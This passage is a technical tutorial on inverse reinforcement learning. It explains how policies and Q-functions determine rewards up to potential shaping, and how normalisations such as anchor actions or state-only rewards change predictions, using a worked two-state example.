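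Some researchers keep the endless world and maximise the average reward per step, so they need a substitute for the discount's shrinking effect. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which studies large populations of interacting agents, introduces a minorisation condition to make its soft Bellman operator a strict contraction. Conditions of this type usually require that every action in every state have some minimum chance of leading to a common set of next states. The two-state world would not meet such a condition, because staying in A and staying in B have no next state in common.

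### Which rewards the lemma covers

Garg and colleagues allow any function of state and action as a reward, and any such function as a Q-function. The two-state world has four state-action pairs, so each is a free choice of four numbers. If the reward may depend only on the state, just two numbers are free, and most tables Q no longer correspond to a permitted reward. The advantage of staying over switching in A would have to be the negative of the same advantage in B, since both come only from the difference between V(A) and V(B). The coin-tosser's Q-values break this rule, because the advantage is −0.25 in A and +1.25 in B. Someone who trains a Q-function freely and then interprets the result as a reward for being in certain states is therefore assuming that the reward depends only on the state, which the lemma does not guarantee.

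If the reward can also depend on the next state, the opposite problem arises, because many rewards share the same Q-function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Q-function then determines the reward only up to S'-redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each action the same. For example, if staying in B fails one time in ten, a reward of 1 for every attempt and a reward of 10/9 for every success have the same average, and so give the same Q-function. The theorem covers the Q-function of any fixed policy, the ordinary optimal Q-function and the soft-optimal Q-function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that every policy derived from these Q-functions has the same ambiguity. The lemma recovers r(s,a), the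 expected reward of an action, which is all the detail about the reward that an agent needs to maximise expected reward plus entropy.

The number of states can be infinite. Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, treat every possible sequence of tokens as a state and repeat the proof with an infinite matrix. The Q-functions must then be bounded, because step 3 compares largest entries and an unbounded function has none. For example, suppose an agent adds one token at every step forever, with γ = ½. Adding 2ⁿ to the Q-value of every action taken after n tokens raises the next soft value by 2ⁿ⁺¹. Discounting halves this to 2ⁿ, which cancels the increase in Q, so T^π returns the same reward as before. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that, for Q-functions without an entropy bonus, the Bellman operator of a fixed policy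 is invertible on bounded functions, and the solution is the only bounded one.

### A policy that is optimal for nothing

The proof assumes no relation between π and r. For example, tossing a coin is a poor way to collect the reward in B, since the soft-optimal policy for this reward stays in B with probability 0.794. The coin-toss policy still has a soft Q-function, and T^π recovers the reward from it. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, prove the same lemma without the entropy bonus, where the formula becomes r = (I − γP^π)Q, and stress that the policy may be far from optimal.

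It may even leave out some actions entirely. If π(a|s) = 0, then log π(a|s) is minus infinity, and the matrix form asks for zero times infinity. The trouble lies in the notation. A state's entropy is finite for every policy, because p log p goes to zero as p does, so one can compute the entropy H of each state directly and write

(T^πQ)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[H(s') + Σ_a' π(a'|s')Q(s',a')].

All quantities here are finite, and I − γP^π is still invertible. An agent that always stays has zero entropy, and its soft values are 0 in A and 2 in B. Its Q-values are 0 for staying in A, 1 for switching from A, 2 for staying in B and 0 for switching from B. Subtracting half of the next state's soft value from each Q-value recovers the original rewards, including those for the two switches that the agent never makes. Policies that never take some actions also occur in practice. Cundy and Ermon give a language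 model an extra backspace action, and the policy that represents their training texts never uses it.

The lemma does require π to stay the same. Hejna and Sadigh describe the Q-function and the reward as interchangeable under a fixed policy, but their algorithm improves its policy as it learns. They report that the implicit reward, the one they compute from Q, therefore shifts during training and sometimes makes learning less stable than it would be with a fixed reward. In the two-state world, for example, if the agent replaces its coin-flip policy with the softmax of its own Q-values and leaves those values unchanged, the implicit reward for staying in B drops from 1 to 0.908.

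### Two inverse operators

That lower number comes from a second operator, in which the policy is no longer a separate input. The optimal inverse operator uses the log-sum-exp of Q as the soft value:

(T*Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[log Σ_a' exp Q(s',a')].

T^π finds the reward for which Q is the soft Q-function of a given policy, while T* finds the reward for which Q is the soft-optimal Q-function. T* is also one-to-one, but the matrix proof does not apply to it because the softmax policy changes with Q. Garg and colleagues instead use a contraction argument, which shows that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution for every reward. Hejna and Sadigh need T* to be one-to-one in a convergence proof, but they cite their lemma for a fixed policy, which does not cover this case. The contraction argument fills this gap.

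A short calculation gives the exact distance between the two operators. Let π_Q be the softmax of Q, so that log π_Q(a|s) = Q(s,a) − log Σ_b exp Q(s,b). Then Q − log π equals the log-sum-exp minus log(π/π_Q), and averaging over the actions of π gives

V^π(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) − KL(π‖π_Q).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_Q) under π, which measures how far π is from the softmax. It is zero when the two policies agree in that state and positive otherwise. It follows that

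T^πQ − T*Q = γE[KL(π‖π_Q) in the next state].

T* therefore never returns a higher reward than T^π. They return the same reward for a given Q exactly when π is the softmax of Q in every state that some action can lead to.

The softmax of the coin-tosser's Q-values stays in B with probability 0.777 and switches from A with probability 0.562. The divergence from the coin is 0.184 in B and 0.008 in A. T* subtracts half of each state's divergence from the rewards of actions that lead to that state. The table compares the results with those of two other inversions. One leaves out the entropy bonus, as Hejna and Sadigh do. The other uses the maximum of the next Q-values, as Piot and colleagues did in 2016.

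| State and action | Q | T^π | T* | T^π without entropy | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.818 | 0 | −0.004 | 0.347 | 0.284 |
| A, switch | 1.068 | 0 | −0.092 | 0.347 | 0.034 |
| B, stay | 2.068 | 1 | 0.908 | 1.347 | 1.034 |
| B, switch | 0.818 | 0 | −0.004 | 0.347 | 0.284 |

All four operators are one-to-one. For the maximum, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that any continuous Q is the ordinary optimal Q-function of the reward in the last column, again because the matching Bellman equation has a unique solution. Each column gives the correct reward for a different agent, and that agent can't be identified from the Q-values alone. Leaving out the entropy is the least harmful error here, because the coin-flip policy has the same entropy in both states, which makes the error the same for every state-action pair. If the policy were more random in some states than in others,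 the error would vary with the next state.

T^π and T* also respond differently when one combines Q-functions. For a fixed policy, T^π is affine, meaning that it multiplies Q by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed column:

T^πQ = (I − γP^π)Q + γP^π log π.

The appendix of *IQ-Learn* omits the discount and one of the entropy terms from this relation, but T^π is still affine, so it maps the average of two Q-functions to the average of their rewards. For example, a table of zeros gives a reward of −0.347 for every pair under either operator. Averaging it with the coin-tosser's table halves the coin-tosser's Q-values. For staying in B, T^π then returns 0.327, halfway between −0.347 and 1. T* returns 0.303, which is above 0.281, the halfway point between its rewards for the two original tables. T* subtracts a discounted log-sum-exp, which is convex, so its reward for an average is never below the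 halfway point.

### The missing input

An observer needs both π and Q to use T^π, but can learn only π from behaviour. In each state, the two-state agent takes each of its two actions with probability 1/2. Under that policy, every table of four numbers is the soft Q-function of some reward, and every reward has such a table, so the lemma does not rule out any Q-function or reward.

If we assume that the agent is soft-optimal, fewer Q-tables are possible. Its policy must be the softmax of Q, and it chooses both actions with equal probability, so the two actions in each state must have equal Q-values. This is true of a table of zeros, and of a table with 0 for both actions in A and 2 for both in B. T* maps the table of zeros to a reward of −0.347 for every state-action pair. It maps the second table to −0.347 for staying in A, −1.347 for switching from A, 0.653 for staying in B and 1.653 for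 switching from B. A soft-optimal agent would choose each action with probability 1/2 under either reward, and the two rewards differ only by potential shaping.

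## What a policy alone determines

The coin-tosser's two Q-functions agree in state A and differ by 2 for both actions in state B. In general, two Q-functions lead to the same soft-optimal policy exactly when their difference depends only on the state. To see why, take the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy:

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the soft advantage, and an observer who knows the policy and the temperature can calculate it for every action. But adding any number v(s) to all the Q-values in a state s also changes the state's soft value by v(s), so the soft advantage stays the same. The observer therefore knows Q except for one number per state.

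The operator T*, which turns a soft-optimal Q-function into its reward, carries this uncertainty over to the reward. If Q rises by v(s), the future value that T* subtracts rises by γE[v(s')], so

T*(Q + v) = T*Q + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

The added term v(s) − γE[v(s')] is potential shaping, and rewards that differ only by such terms form a shaping class. The simplest Q-function to start from is λ log π. Its log-sum-exp is λ log Σ π(a|s) = λ log 1 = 0, so T* subtracts nothing and returns λ log π as the reward. Adding potential shaping to this reward gives the others in its class.

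### One reward for each value function

Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, any discount below 1, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with soft value v:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

The proof needs only the soft Bellman equation.

1. Suppose π is soft-optimal with soft value v. Then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and by definition Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s')]. Solving for r gives the formula, so no other reward is possible.
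2. Now start from the formula. The score of an action, r(s,a) + γE[v(s')], equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The log-sum-exp of these scores is v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s), so v satisfies the soft Bellman equation for this reward.
3. That equation has only one solution, so v is the soft value. The softmax of the scores is exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s), so π is the soft-optimal policy.

Cao and colleagues prove the third step without the contraction argument. They define g as the gap between the true soft value and v, divided by λ, and show that exp g(s) is the average of exp(γE[g(s')]) over the policy's actions. Jensen's inequality then gives min g ≥ γ min g, so g is never negative. The same equation gives max g ≤ γ max g, so g is never positive. The gap is therefore zero.

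Every action must have a positive probability because log 0 is minus infinity, so a policy that never takes some action is not soft-optimal for any finite reward. When the observer estimates the policy from records, small differences in how often a rare action appears can change its inferred reward substantially. Seeing an action twice in a thousand visits instead of once raises its inferred reward by log 2, or 0.693, at λ = 1, which is as much as a change in probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

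Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward table has nk numbers. The policy determines only n(k − 1) of them, because its probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining n are the values of v. In the two-state world, the reward has four numbers and the policy determines two. Different choices of v always give different rewards. If two choices gave the same reward, their difference w would satisfy w(s) = γE[w(s')] for every state and action, which is possible only if w is zero, since γ is below 1. One of the n free numbers corresponds to adding the same constant c to every reward, which raises v by c/(1 − γ) in every state.

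### Three rewards for one policy

Suppose an agent in the two-state world prefers B, switching from A to B and staying in B with probability 0.8 each. The discount is still 0.5 and the temperature 1. The table gives the rewards for three choices of v, with v(A) = 0 in each.

| State and action | Probability | v(B) = 0 | v(B) = 1 | v(B) = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
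| A, switch | 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.723 | 0.277 |
| B, stay | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.277 | −0.723 |
| B, switch | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.609 | −2.609 |

With v(B) = 1, the agent seems to receive a penalty of 0.723 for moving to B and then a reward of 0.277 for each step it stays there. With v(B) = −1, it seems to receive a reward of 0.277 for moving to B and a penalty of 0.723 for each step it stays, and it usually stays only because the penalty for leaving is larger, at 2.609. The soft-optimal policy is the same in all three columns.

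Some comparisons come out the same under all three rewards. Suppose the agent starts in A and must be in B two steps later. It can switch and then stay, or stay and then switch. With v(B) = 1, the discounted rewards of these paths are −0.585 and −1.971. With v(B) = −1, they are −0.085 and −1.471. The difference is log 4, or 1.386, in both cases. Over k steps, the shaping terms add up to v(start) − γᵏv(end), because the potentials of the states in between cancel. A policy therefore determines the difference in discounted reward between any two paths with the same start, end and length, at least where the dynamics are deterministic. Comparing a path that ends in A with one that ends in B requires knowing v.

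### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

The column with v(B) = 0 contains the logarithms of the action probabilities. This reward is never positive, and it gives every state a soft value of zero. In the example, the expected reward at each step is −0.500 and the entropy bonus is 0.500, so the two cancel.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls λ log π the myopic reward because an agent with this reward can ignore the future and still act soft-optimally. The paper proves that, for problems with a finite number of steps, soft-optimal policies and shaping classes correspond one to one, and that each class contains the λ log π of its policy, so this reward can always represent the class.

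Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two ways of learning from demonstrations. Behavioral cloning fits a policy directly, by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. Their form of inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward under which the demonstrations come closest to the best achievable sum of reward and entropy bonus. If the only candidate rewards are of the form λ log π, the two problems have matching solutions on every dataset, so an analyst who restricts the search this way has fitted a policy and relabelled it as a reward. Any advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over cloning must come from some further assumption about which rewards are plausible.

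### Shaping without changing the goal

Potential shaping originally had a different purpose. An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task may learn slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the ordinary optimal policy unchanged. Their answer is a reward for moving from s to s' of the form

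F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. This is the shaping term used here with the opposite sign, Φ = −v, before averaging over next states. The signs differ because a designer gives promising states a high Φ so that the agent earns something for reaching them, whereas v is the amount by which the soft value rises. Adding F lowers the value of each state by Φ(s).

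For example, suppose an agent without an entropy bonus receives a reward of 1 only for each step it stays in B. Staying in B forever is worth 2. If a designer adds a bonus of 4 for switching from A to B, repeatedly leaving B and returning is worth 2.667, so the agent does that instead. The potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 8 also add 4 for entering B, but they subtract 4 for each step the agent stays there and 8 for leaving. Starting from B, staying is then worth −6 and switching back and forth is worth −8. Both values are exactly 8 less than without any bonus, so the agent stays. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping procedures to added rewards that do not come from a potential.

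The values of all policies, including bad ones, shift together in this way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that shaping terms are the only rewards that, used alone, make no action better than any other, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with its Q-values raised by Φ.

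In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplying by a positive number can make an optimal policy suboptimal "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Only those two changes are therefore safe when the designer does not know the dynamics. Cao and colleagues instead fix the dynamics and ask which rewards are consistent with one soft-optimal policy. These rewards differ only by shaping, because any change in the soft advantages changes the policy's probabilities.

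The difference matters when the dynamics change. Ng and colleagues' term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it adjusts to new dynamics, whereas v(s) − γE[v(s')] still averages over next states under the old dynamics. Suppose the switch action stops working in B, so that both actions leave the agent there. The future is then the same either way, and only the immediate rewards affect the choice. The rewards for different values of v(B) all gave the same policy under the old dynamics, but now a soft-optimal agent chooses the stay action with probability 0.8 if v(B) = 0, 0.708 if v(B) = 1, and 0.868 if v(B) = −1.

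### Rewards that depend on the next state

If the reward also depends on the next state, S'-redistribution adds to the ambiguity, as it does for Q-functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that a soft-optimal policy then determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. In the two-state world, such a reward has eight numbers. The policy supplies two, which leaves six undetermined, two because of shaping and four because of redistribution.

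This helps to explain a puzzling remark by Cao and colleagues. Having described Ng and colleagues' result, they write that shaping potentials do not describe all the rewards that correspond to a given policy when the dynamics are fixed. Their own theorem seems to imply the opposite. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ make the same policy soft-optimal with soft values v₁ and v₂, subtracting one formula from the other gives

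r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = w(s) − γE[w(s')], with w = v₁ − v₂.

The two rewards therefore differ only by potential shaping. For rewards r(s,a) and a soft-optimal agent, shaping potentials do describe every possibility.

The remark is correct in two other settings. If rewards depend on the next state, shaping alone misses the redistributions. If the agent is optimal in the ordinary sense, shaping alone also misses many rewards. Ng and colleagues studied this second case, and Cao and colleagues may have had it in mind. For example, suppose the agent again earns 1 for staying in B and nothing otherwise. Lowering the reward for leaving B from 0 to −5 does not change the ordinary optimal policy, which never leaves B, but no potential produces this change in the reward. A soft-optimal agent would leave B less often after the change.

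*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* describes every reward consistent with an ordinary optimal agent whose optimal actions are all known. Each state can have any value, as with shaping. Given those values, the Q-value of each optimal action must equal its state's value, and the Q-value of every other action must be lower, by any amount. In the two-state world, these rewards r(s,a) fill a four-dimensional region, whereas the rewards consistent with a soft-optimal policy at a known temperature form a two-dimensional plane.

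*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises Cao and colleagues' restriction to rewards r(s,a) for hiding important structure. The restriction matters little within one environment, where only the average reward over next states affects behaviour, but it matters more when the environment changes. In the original two-state world, an attempt to stay in B always succeeds, so the reward for trying to stay and landing in A could be anything without affecting behaviour. If attempts later start to fail one time in ten, a reward of −1,000 for failure would lower the expected reward of staying by about 100. The 2022 paper proves that wherever an action's next-state probabilities change, reward can be redistributed among the next states to give that action any expected reward under the new dynamics, without changing its expected reward under the old ones.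 The result depends on allowing arbitrary rewards for each next state.

### An unknown temperature

So far, the observer has known λ. Dividing the formula for the reward by λ gives

r(s,a)/λ = log π(a|s) + u(s) − γE[u(s')], with u = v/λ.

The policy therefore determines only the ratio of reward to temperature, up to shaping. Because Cao and colleagues' theorem holds at every positive temperature, a guess about λ cannot be proved wrong from a policy. In the example, the two plans that lead from A to B differ by log 4 if λ is 1, but by 2 log 4, or 2.773, if λ is 2. The coin-tosser is an exception, with the same shaping class at every temperature, because its log π is the same constant everywhere and a constant is a shaping term.

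Assuming the wrong temperature can lead to wrong predictions even if the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the agent that prefers B receives an extra reward of 1 for each step it stays in A, where it currently stays with probability 0.2. If λ is 1, the probability rises to 0.445. If λ is 2, it rises only to 0.305, because the extra reward is smaller relative to the entropy bonus. The choice of v doesn't affect either prediction. Adding the same extra reward to two rewards from the same shaping class leaves the difference between them unchanged, so they remain in one class and lead to the same policy. An observer who knows λ can therefore predict how the agent will respond to a known extra reward without knowing which reward in the class is the true one.

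### Where the agent never goes

Real demonstrations are sequences of states and actions, and they may not cover every state. With unlimited data, a soft-optimal agent tries every action in each state it visits, so the demonstrations miss only the states it cannot reach from its starting point. Suppose the two-state world had a third state, C, that no action in A or B leads to. Someone watching an agent that starts in A would learn nothing about the rewards in C. The 2022 paper proves that, for finite problems, the agent's paths determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution and arbitrary changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions.

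An ordinary optimal agent leaves larger gaps in what we can infer about the reward, because it may avoid states that it could easily reach. The rewards in those states can vary widely, but they can't be arbitrarily high, because then the agent would go there.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, again for problems with a finite number of steps. They allow the reward and the potential to change from step to step, with the potential fixed at zero after the last step. Two bounded rewards lead to the same distribution of paths exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes on a set of state-action pairs that the agent visits with probability zero.

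When actions are continuous, each individual action has probability zero, even in states the agent can reach. A driver who picks a steering angle from a continuous range has zero probability of picking exactly ten degrees, so changing the reward for that angle alone wouldn't affect the driver's behaviour. Changing the reward over an interval of angles would affect it if the driver can reach the state and the change isn't merely shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that all soft-optimal agents with the same starting distribution and dynamics assign probability zero to the same sets of paths. The environment therefore determines what an observer can never see, whichever bounded reward the agent has.

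The same result determines when an observer can recover the weights θ of a reward made from features. Changing the weights leaves behaviour the same exactly when the change in reward equals a shaping term on every state-action pair the agent visits. For example, suppose a reward has separate weights for switching from A, staying in B and switching from B. Adding −½, ½ and 1 to these weights adds the shaping term for v(B) = 1, so no amount of data on this agent can distinguish the new weights from the old ones.

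### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers sometimes call the relation between policies, Q-functions and rewards one-to-one without saying what is assumed to be known. The table separates three claims. In all three, the dynamics, discount and temperature are known, and the reward is a function r(s,a) on n states.

| What is known | Required assumption | What follows | Formula | Numbers left free |
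|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy π and its soft Q-function | None about how good π is | One reward | r = Q − γE[V^π(s')] | 0 |
| A soft-optimal Q-function | Q comes from the soft-optimal policy | One reward | r = Q − γE[λ log Σ exp(Q(s',a')/λ)] | 0 |
| A policy π alone | π is soft-optimal and gives every action a positive probability | One shaping class | r = λ log π + v − γE[v(s')] | n |

A soft-optimal Q-function is enough to determine the reward because it also determines the soft value, which a policy does not. It is a mistake to train a Q-function only to reproduce an agent's policy and then cite the one-to-one map between Q-functions and rewards as evidence that the resulting reward is the agent's own. Adding any nonzero function v(s) to that Q-function leaves its policy unchanged but makes T* return a different reward.

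## Choosing one reward from the class

To choose a single reward from the shaping class, an analyst has to add a condition, called a normalisation. Econometricians usually fix the reward of one action, and many machine-learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the state. IQ-Learn instead selects a reward through a penalty on the reward during training. These conditions can give very different rewards for the same behaviour.

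### When the choice matters

While the dynamics and the discount stay the same, any reward in the class can be used to compare policies, because potential shaping shifts all their values from a given state by the same amount. The two-state agent from earlier takes the action leading to B with probability 0.8. Starting in A, it could move to B and stay there, or stay in A forever. If its reward is log π, these plans have values of −0.446 and −3.219. Another reward in the class gives 2.773 for either action in B and zero for either action in A, so the plans have values of 2.773 and 0. Under both rewards, the first plan's value is 2.773 higher.

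*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* adds that log π is enough to predict what the agent would do if it lost some actions or its temperature changed. For example, halving the temperature raises the probability of 0.8 to 0.941 under every reward in the class. The paper limits these results to the original dynamics and discount.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong when the dynamics change. Take the reward with soft value v under the old dynamics, at λ = 1, then add and subtract the expected v under the new dynamics:

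r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + γ(E_new[v(s')] − E_old[v(s')]) + v(s) − γE_new[v(s')].

The last two terms are potential shaping in the new world, so they do not affect behaviour there. The agent therefore acts as if its reward were log π plus the middle term, which measures how much the change has improved or worsened the state that each action leads to. This term depends on v, which the old behaviour does not determine.

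Suppose the switch action stops working in A, so that both actions leave the agent there. The middle term is zero for staying and ½(v(A) − v(B)) for switching. Since both actions now have the same future, the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of staying) are

log 4 − ½(v(B) − v(A)).

Each normalisation fixes v(B) − v(A) and therefore makes a definite prediction about what the agent will do.

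### Log π and anchor actions

The simplest normalisation sets v to zero everywhere, which leaves log π as the reward. The middle term is then zero for any new dynamics, so an analyst who uses log π as the reward under new dynamics will always predict that the agent keeps its old policy. With the broken switch, the analyst predicts that the agent still chooses to switch with probability 0.80.

Like Magnac and Thesmar, an analyst can instead choose an anchor action a† and claim to know its reward g(s) in every state. The anchor is often the option of doing nothing, with a reward of zero. Putting the known reward into the formula for the class and solving for v(s) gives

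v(s) = g(s) − log π(a†|s) + γE[v(s')],

where s' is the state that follows the anchor action. This is an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and earns g(s) − log π(a†|s) each time. It contains no maximum or log-sum-exp, so it is linear, and the contraction argument shows that it has exactly one solution. The anchor therefore selects exactly one reward.

If switching earns 0 in both states, the equations are v(A) = 0.223 + ½v(B) and v(B) = 1.609 + ½v(A). Their solution is v(A) = 1.370 and v(B) = 2.295, and staying then earns −0.924 in A and 0.924 in B. If staying earns 0 instead, v(A) is 3.219 and v(B) is 0.446, and switching earns 2.773 in A and −2.773 in B. The choice of anchor therefore changes which state is more valuable, from B under the first to A under the second. Under the second anchor, the agent usually leaves A only because switching there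 earns a large reward. After the switch breaks, the predicted probability of choosing it in A is 0.72 under the first anchor and 0.94 under the second.

Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, generalise the anchor. They fix the average reward in each state under some reference distribution μ over actions:

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

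An anchor action corresponds to a μ that puts all its weight on one action in each state, and that action may differ between states. A uniform μ with g = 0 makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. The most useful case may be μ = π, because g(s) is then the average reward the agent receives in state s, which separate records can sometimes supply. A hospital may have data on how patients fared under standard care but no record of each treatment decision. In the two-state world, if records showed that the agent earns on average 1 more per step in B than in A, v(B) − v(A) would have to be 1.

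### Estimating a normalised reward

With real data, the analyst knows neither the policy nor the dynamics exactly. Van der Laan and colleagues propose a three-step procedure called GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward).

1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state. The logarithms of its probabilities estimate log π.
2. Estimate the Q-function that solves Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s',a')], where a' comes from μ. One way is to start from Q = 0 and repeatedly fit a regression to the right-hand side, using the recorded transitions.
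3. Compute r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s)Q(s,b) + g(s).

This Q is the ordinary Q-function of a fictitious agent that follows μ and earns log π − g, not the actual agent's soft Q-function. Its average under μ in each state s is −v(s), so the third step reproduces the formula for the class with the right v. The procedure doesn't require solving a planning problem for each trial reward, as Rust's nested loops did.

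The paper bounds the root-mean-square error of the reward by two terms, one for the error in Q and one for the error in log π. The second term grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Both terms are multiplied by the square root of the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s). If the agent takes the anchor action only one time in a hundred in some state, that factor is 10. With suitable regression methods, the statistical error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of transitions. But it grows as the agent's rarest action becomes rarer, so the reward is hard to recover from nearly deterministic behaviour even when the normalisation is correct.

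An earlier method, DeepPQR (Sinong Geng and colleagues, 2020), estimates the anchor's values only from occasions on which the agent took the anchor action, while GenPQR can learn from every transition. In a simulation with 200 recorded trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. In a further test, the number of actions increased from 5 to 40 with the same amount of data, so the anchor appeared about 800 times instead of 6,400. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

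They also tested the case μ = π, with 20 actions and a second dataset that contained states and outcomes but no actions. With 100 extra trajectories, this did about as well as GenPQR with an anchor. With 5,000, it cut the error from 0.443 to 0.210. The anchor action had a true reward of zero in all these simulations, so the results measure how well each method estimates a reward once the normalisation is correct. An analyst can't use them to check whether doing nothing is really worth zero to a patient or a driver.

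### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the state, two actions in the same state can differ only in where they lead. Their log-probabilities must then satisfy

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γE[v(s') after a] − γE[v(s') after b].

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy exactly when some v solves all of these equations. For the 0.8 policy, the equation is ½(v(B) − v(A)) = log 4 in both states, so v(B) − v(A) is 2.773, and the reward in B is also 2.773 higher than in A. Once the switch breaks, the choice of action in A makes no difference, so the agent should choose each action with probability 0.50.

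All four rewards in this table produce the same behaviour in the original world. The last column gives the predicted probability of choosing the broken switch in A.

| Normalisation | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | v(B) − v(A) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π | −1.609 | −0.223 | −0.223 | −1.609 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Switching earns 0 | −0.924 | 0 | 0.924 | 0 | 0.924 | 0.72 |
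| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 2.773 | 0 | −2.773 | −2.773 | 0.94 |
| State-only, zero in A | 0 | 0 | 2.773 | 2.773 | 2.773 | 0.50 |

Unlike an anchor, the state-only assumption can conflict with the data. If the agent stayed in B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, ½(v(B) − v(A)) would have to equal log 1.5 in state B but still log 4 in state A, so no state-only reward would fit. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for v, which makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. Here that gives v(B) − v(A) = 1.792, and in both states switching earns 0.490 more than staying. This reward still explains the policy exactly, because every choice of v gives a reward that does.

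A policy that passes the test may still come from a reward that depends on actions. For example, the 0.8 policy passes, but both anchored rewards in the table also produce it.

Several state-only rewards can also fit the same policy. Suppose a world has two morning states and two evening states, and every action leads from morning to evening or from evening to the next morning. At γ = ½, adding 1 to both morning rewards and subtracting 2 from both evening rewards doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because mornings and evenings alternate whatever the agent does. An observer could learn which morning state the agent prefers, but not whether it prefers mornings to evenings.

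*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, gives a condition that excludes such worlds. Its method trains a reward and a policy together and aims for rewards that carry over to new environments. Cao and colleagues object that the condition is imprecise about the role of actions and too weak on some readings. In their version, two states are linked if some state can lead to both, perhaps through different actions. A state-only reward is then unique up to an added constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states, provided that the dynamics are deterministic or each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. The states are connected in the two-state world, because A can lead to both A and B, but not in the other world, where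 no state can lead to both a morning and an evening.

State-only rewards transfer if the agent's true reward depends only on the state and the observer's dynamics meet this condition. The reward is then determined up to a constant, which does not affect the policy under any dynamics. If the true reward depends on actions, the transferred reward can be badly wrong. An agent that earns nothing for switching and has the rewards in the table's second row would choose the broken switch with probability 0.72, but an analyst who assumed a state-only reward would predict 0.50. The analyst could not have detected this error from the agent's original behaviour.

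### Watching the agent in a second world

More data can take the place of an assumption. Suppose the observer sees the agent after the switch in A has broken, once it has learned about the change and adjusted its plans. Rearranging the expression for the log-odds gives

v(B) − v(A) = 2(log 4 − log-odds of switching in A).

The difference is 2.773 if the agent now chooses the switch half the time, and zero if it chooses the switch 80% of the time. Either way, the observer now knows v, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

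Cao and colleagues generalise this to any two soft-optimal agents, or one agent observed twice, with the same reward but different dynamics or discounts. Mark everything in the second setting with a tilde. The two formulas for the reward must agree, so

log π(a|s) − log π̃(a|s) = ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')] − v(s) + γE[v(s')].

The observer knows the left-hand side. The right-hand side is linear in the unknown values v and ṽ, with one equation for each state and action and two unknowns for each state. Two solutions of such a system always differ by functions w and w̃ that satisfy

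w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action.

The two settings are *value-distinguishing* if this equation forces at least one of w and w̃ to be constant. In that case, if some reward explains both policies, the observer knows one of the value functions up to a constant, and therefore knows that reward up to a constant. If the equations have no solution, no single reward explains both policies.

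The broken switch satisfies the condition. The equation for staying in A gives w(A) = w̃(A), and the equation for switching then gives w(A) = w(B). If the agent chooses the broken switch half the time, its reward must be the state-only one, and it should now stay in B with probability 0.90. Any other probability would show that the reward or the temperature had changed, or that the agent was not soft-optimal.

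Two different discounts are also enough in the two-state world. But they wouldn't show whether an agent prefers mornings to evenings, because a more patient agent can't change the order of mornings and evenings either.

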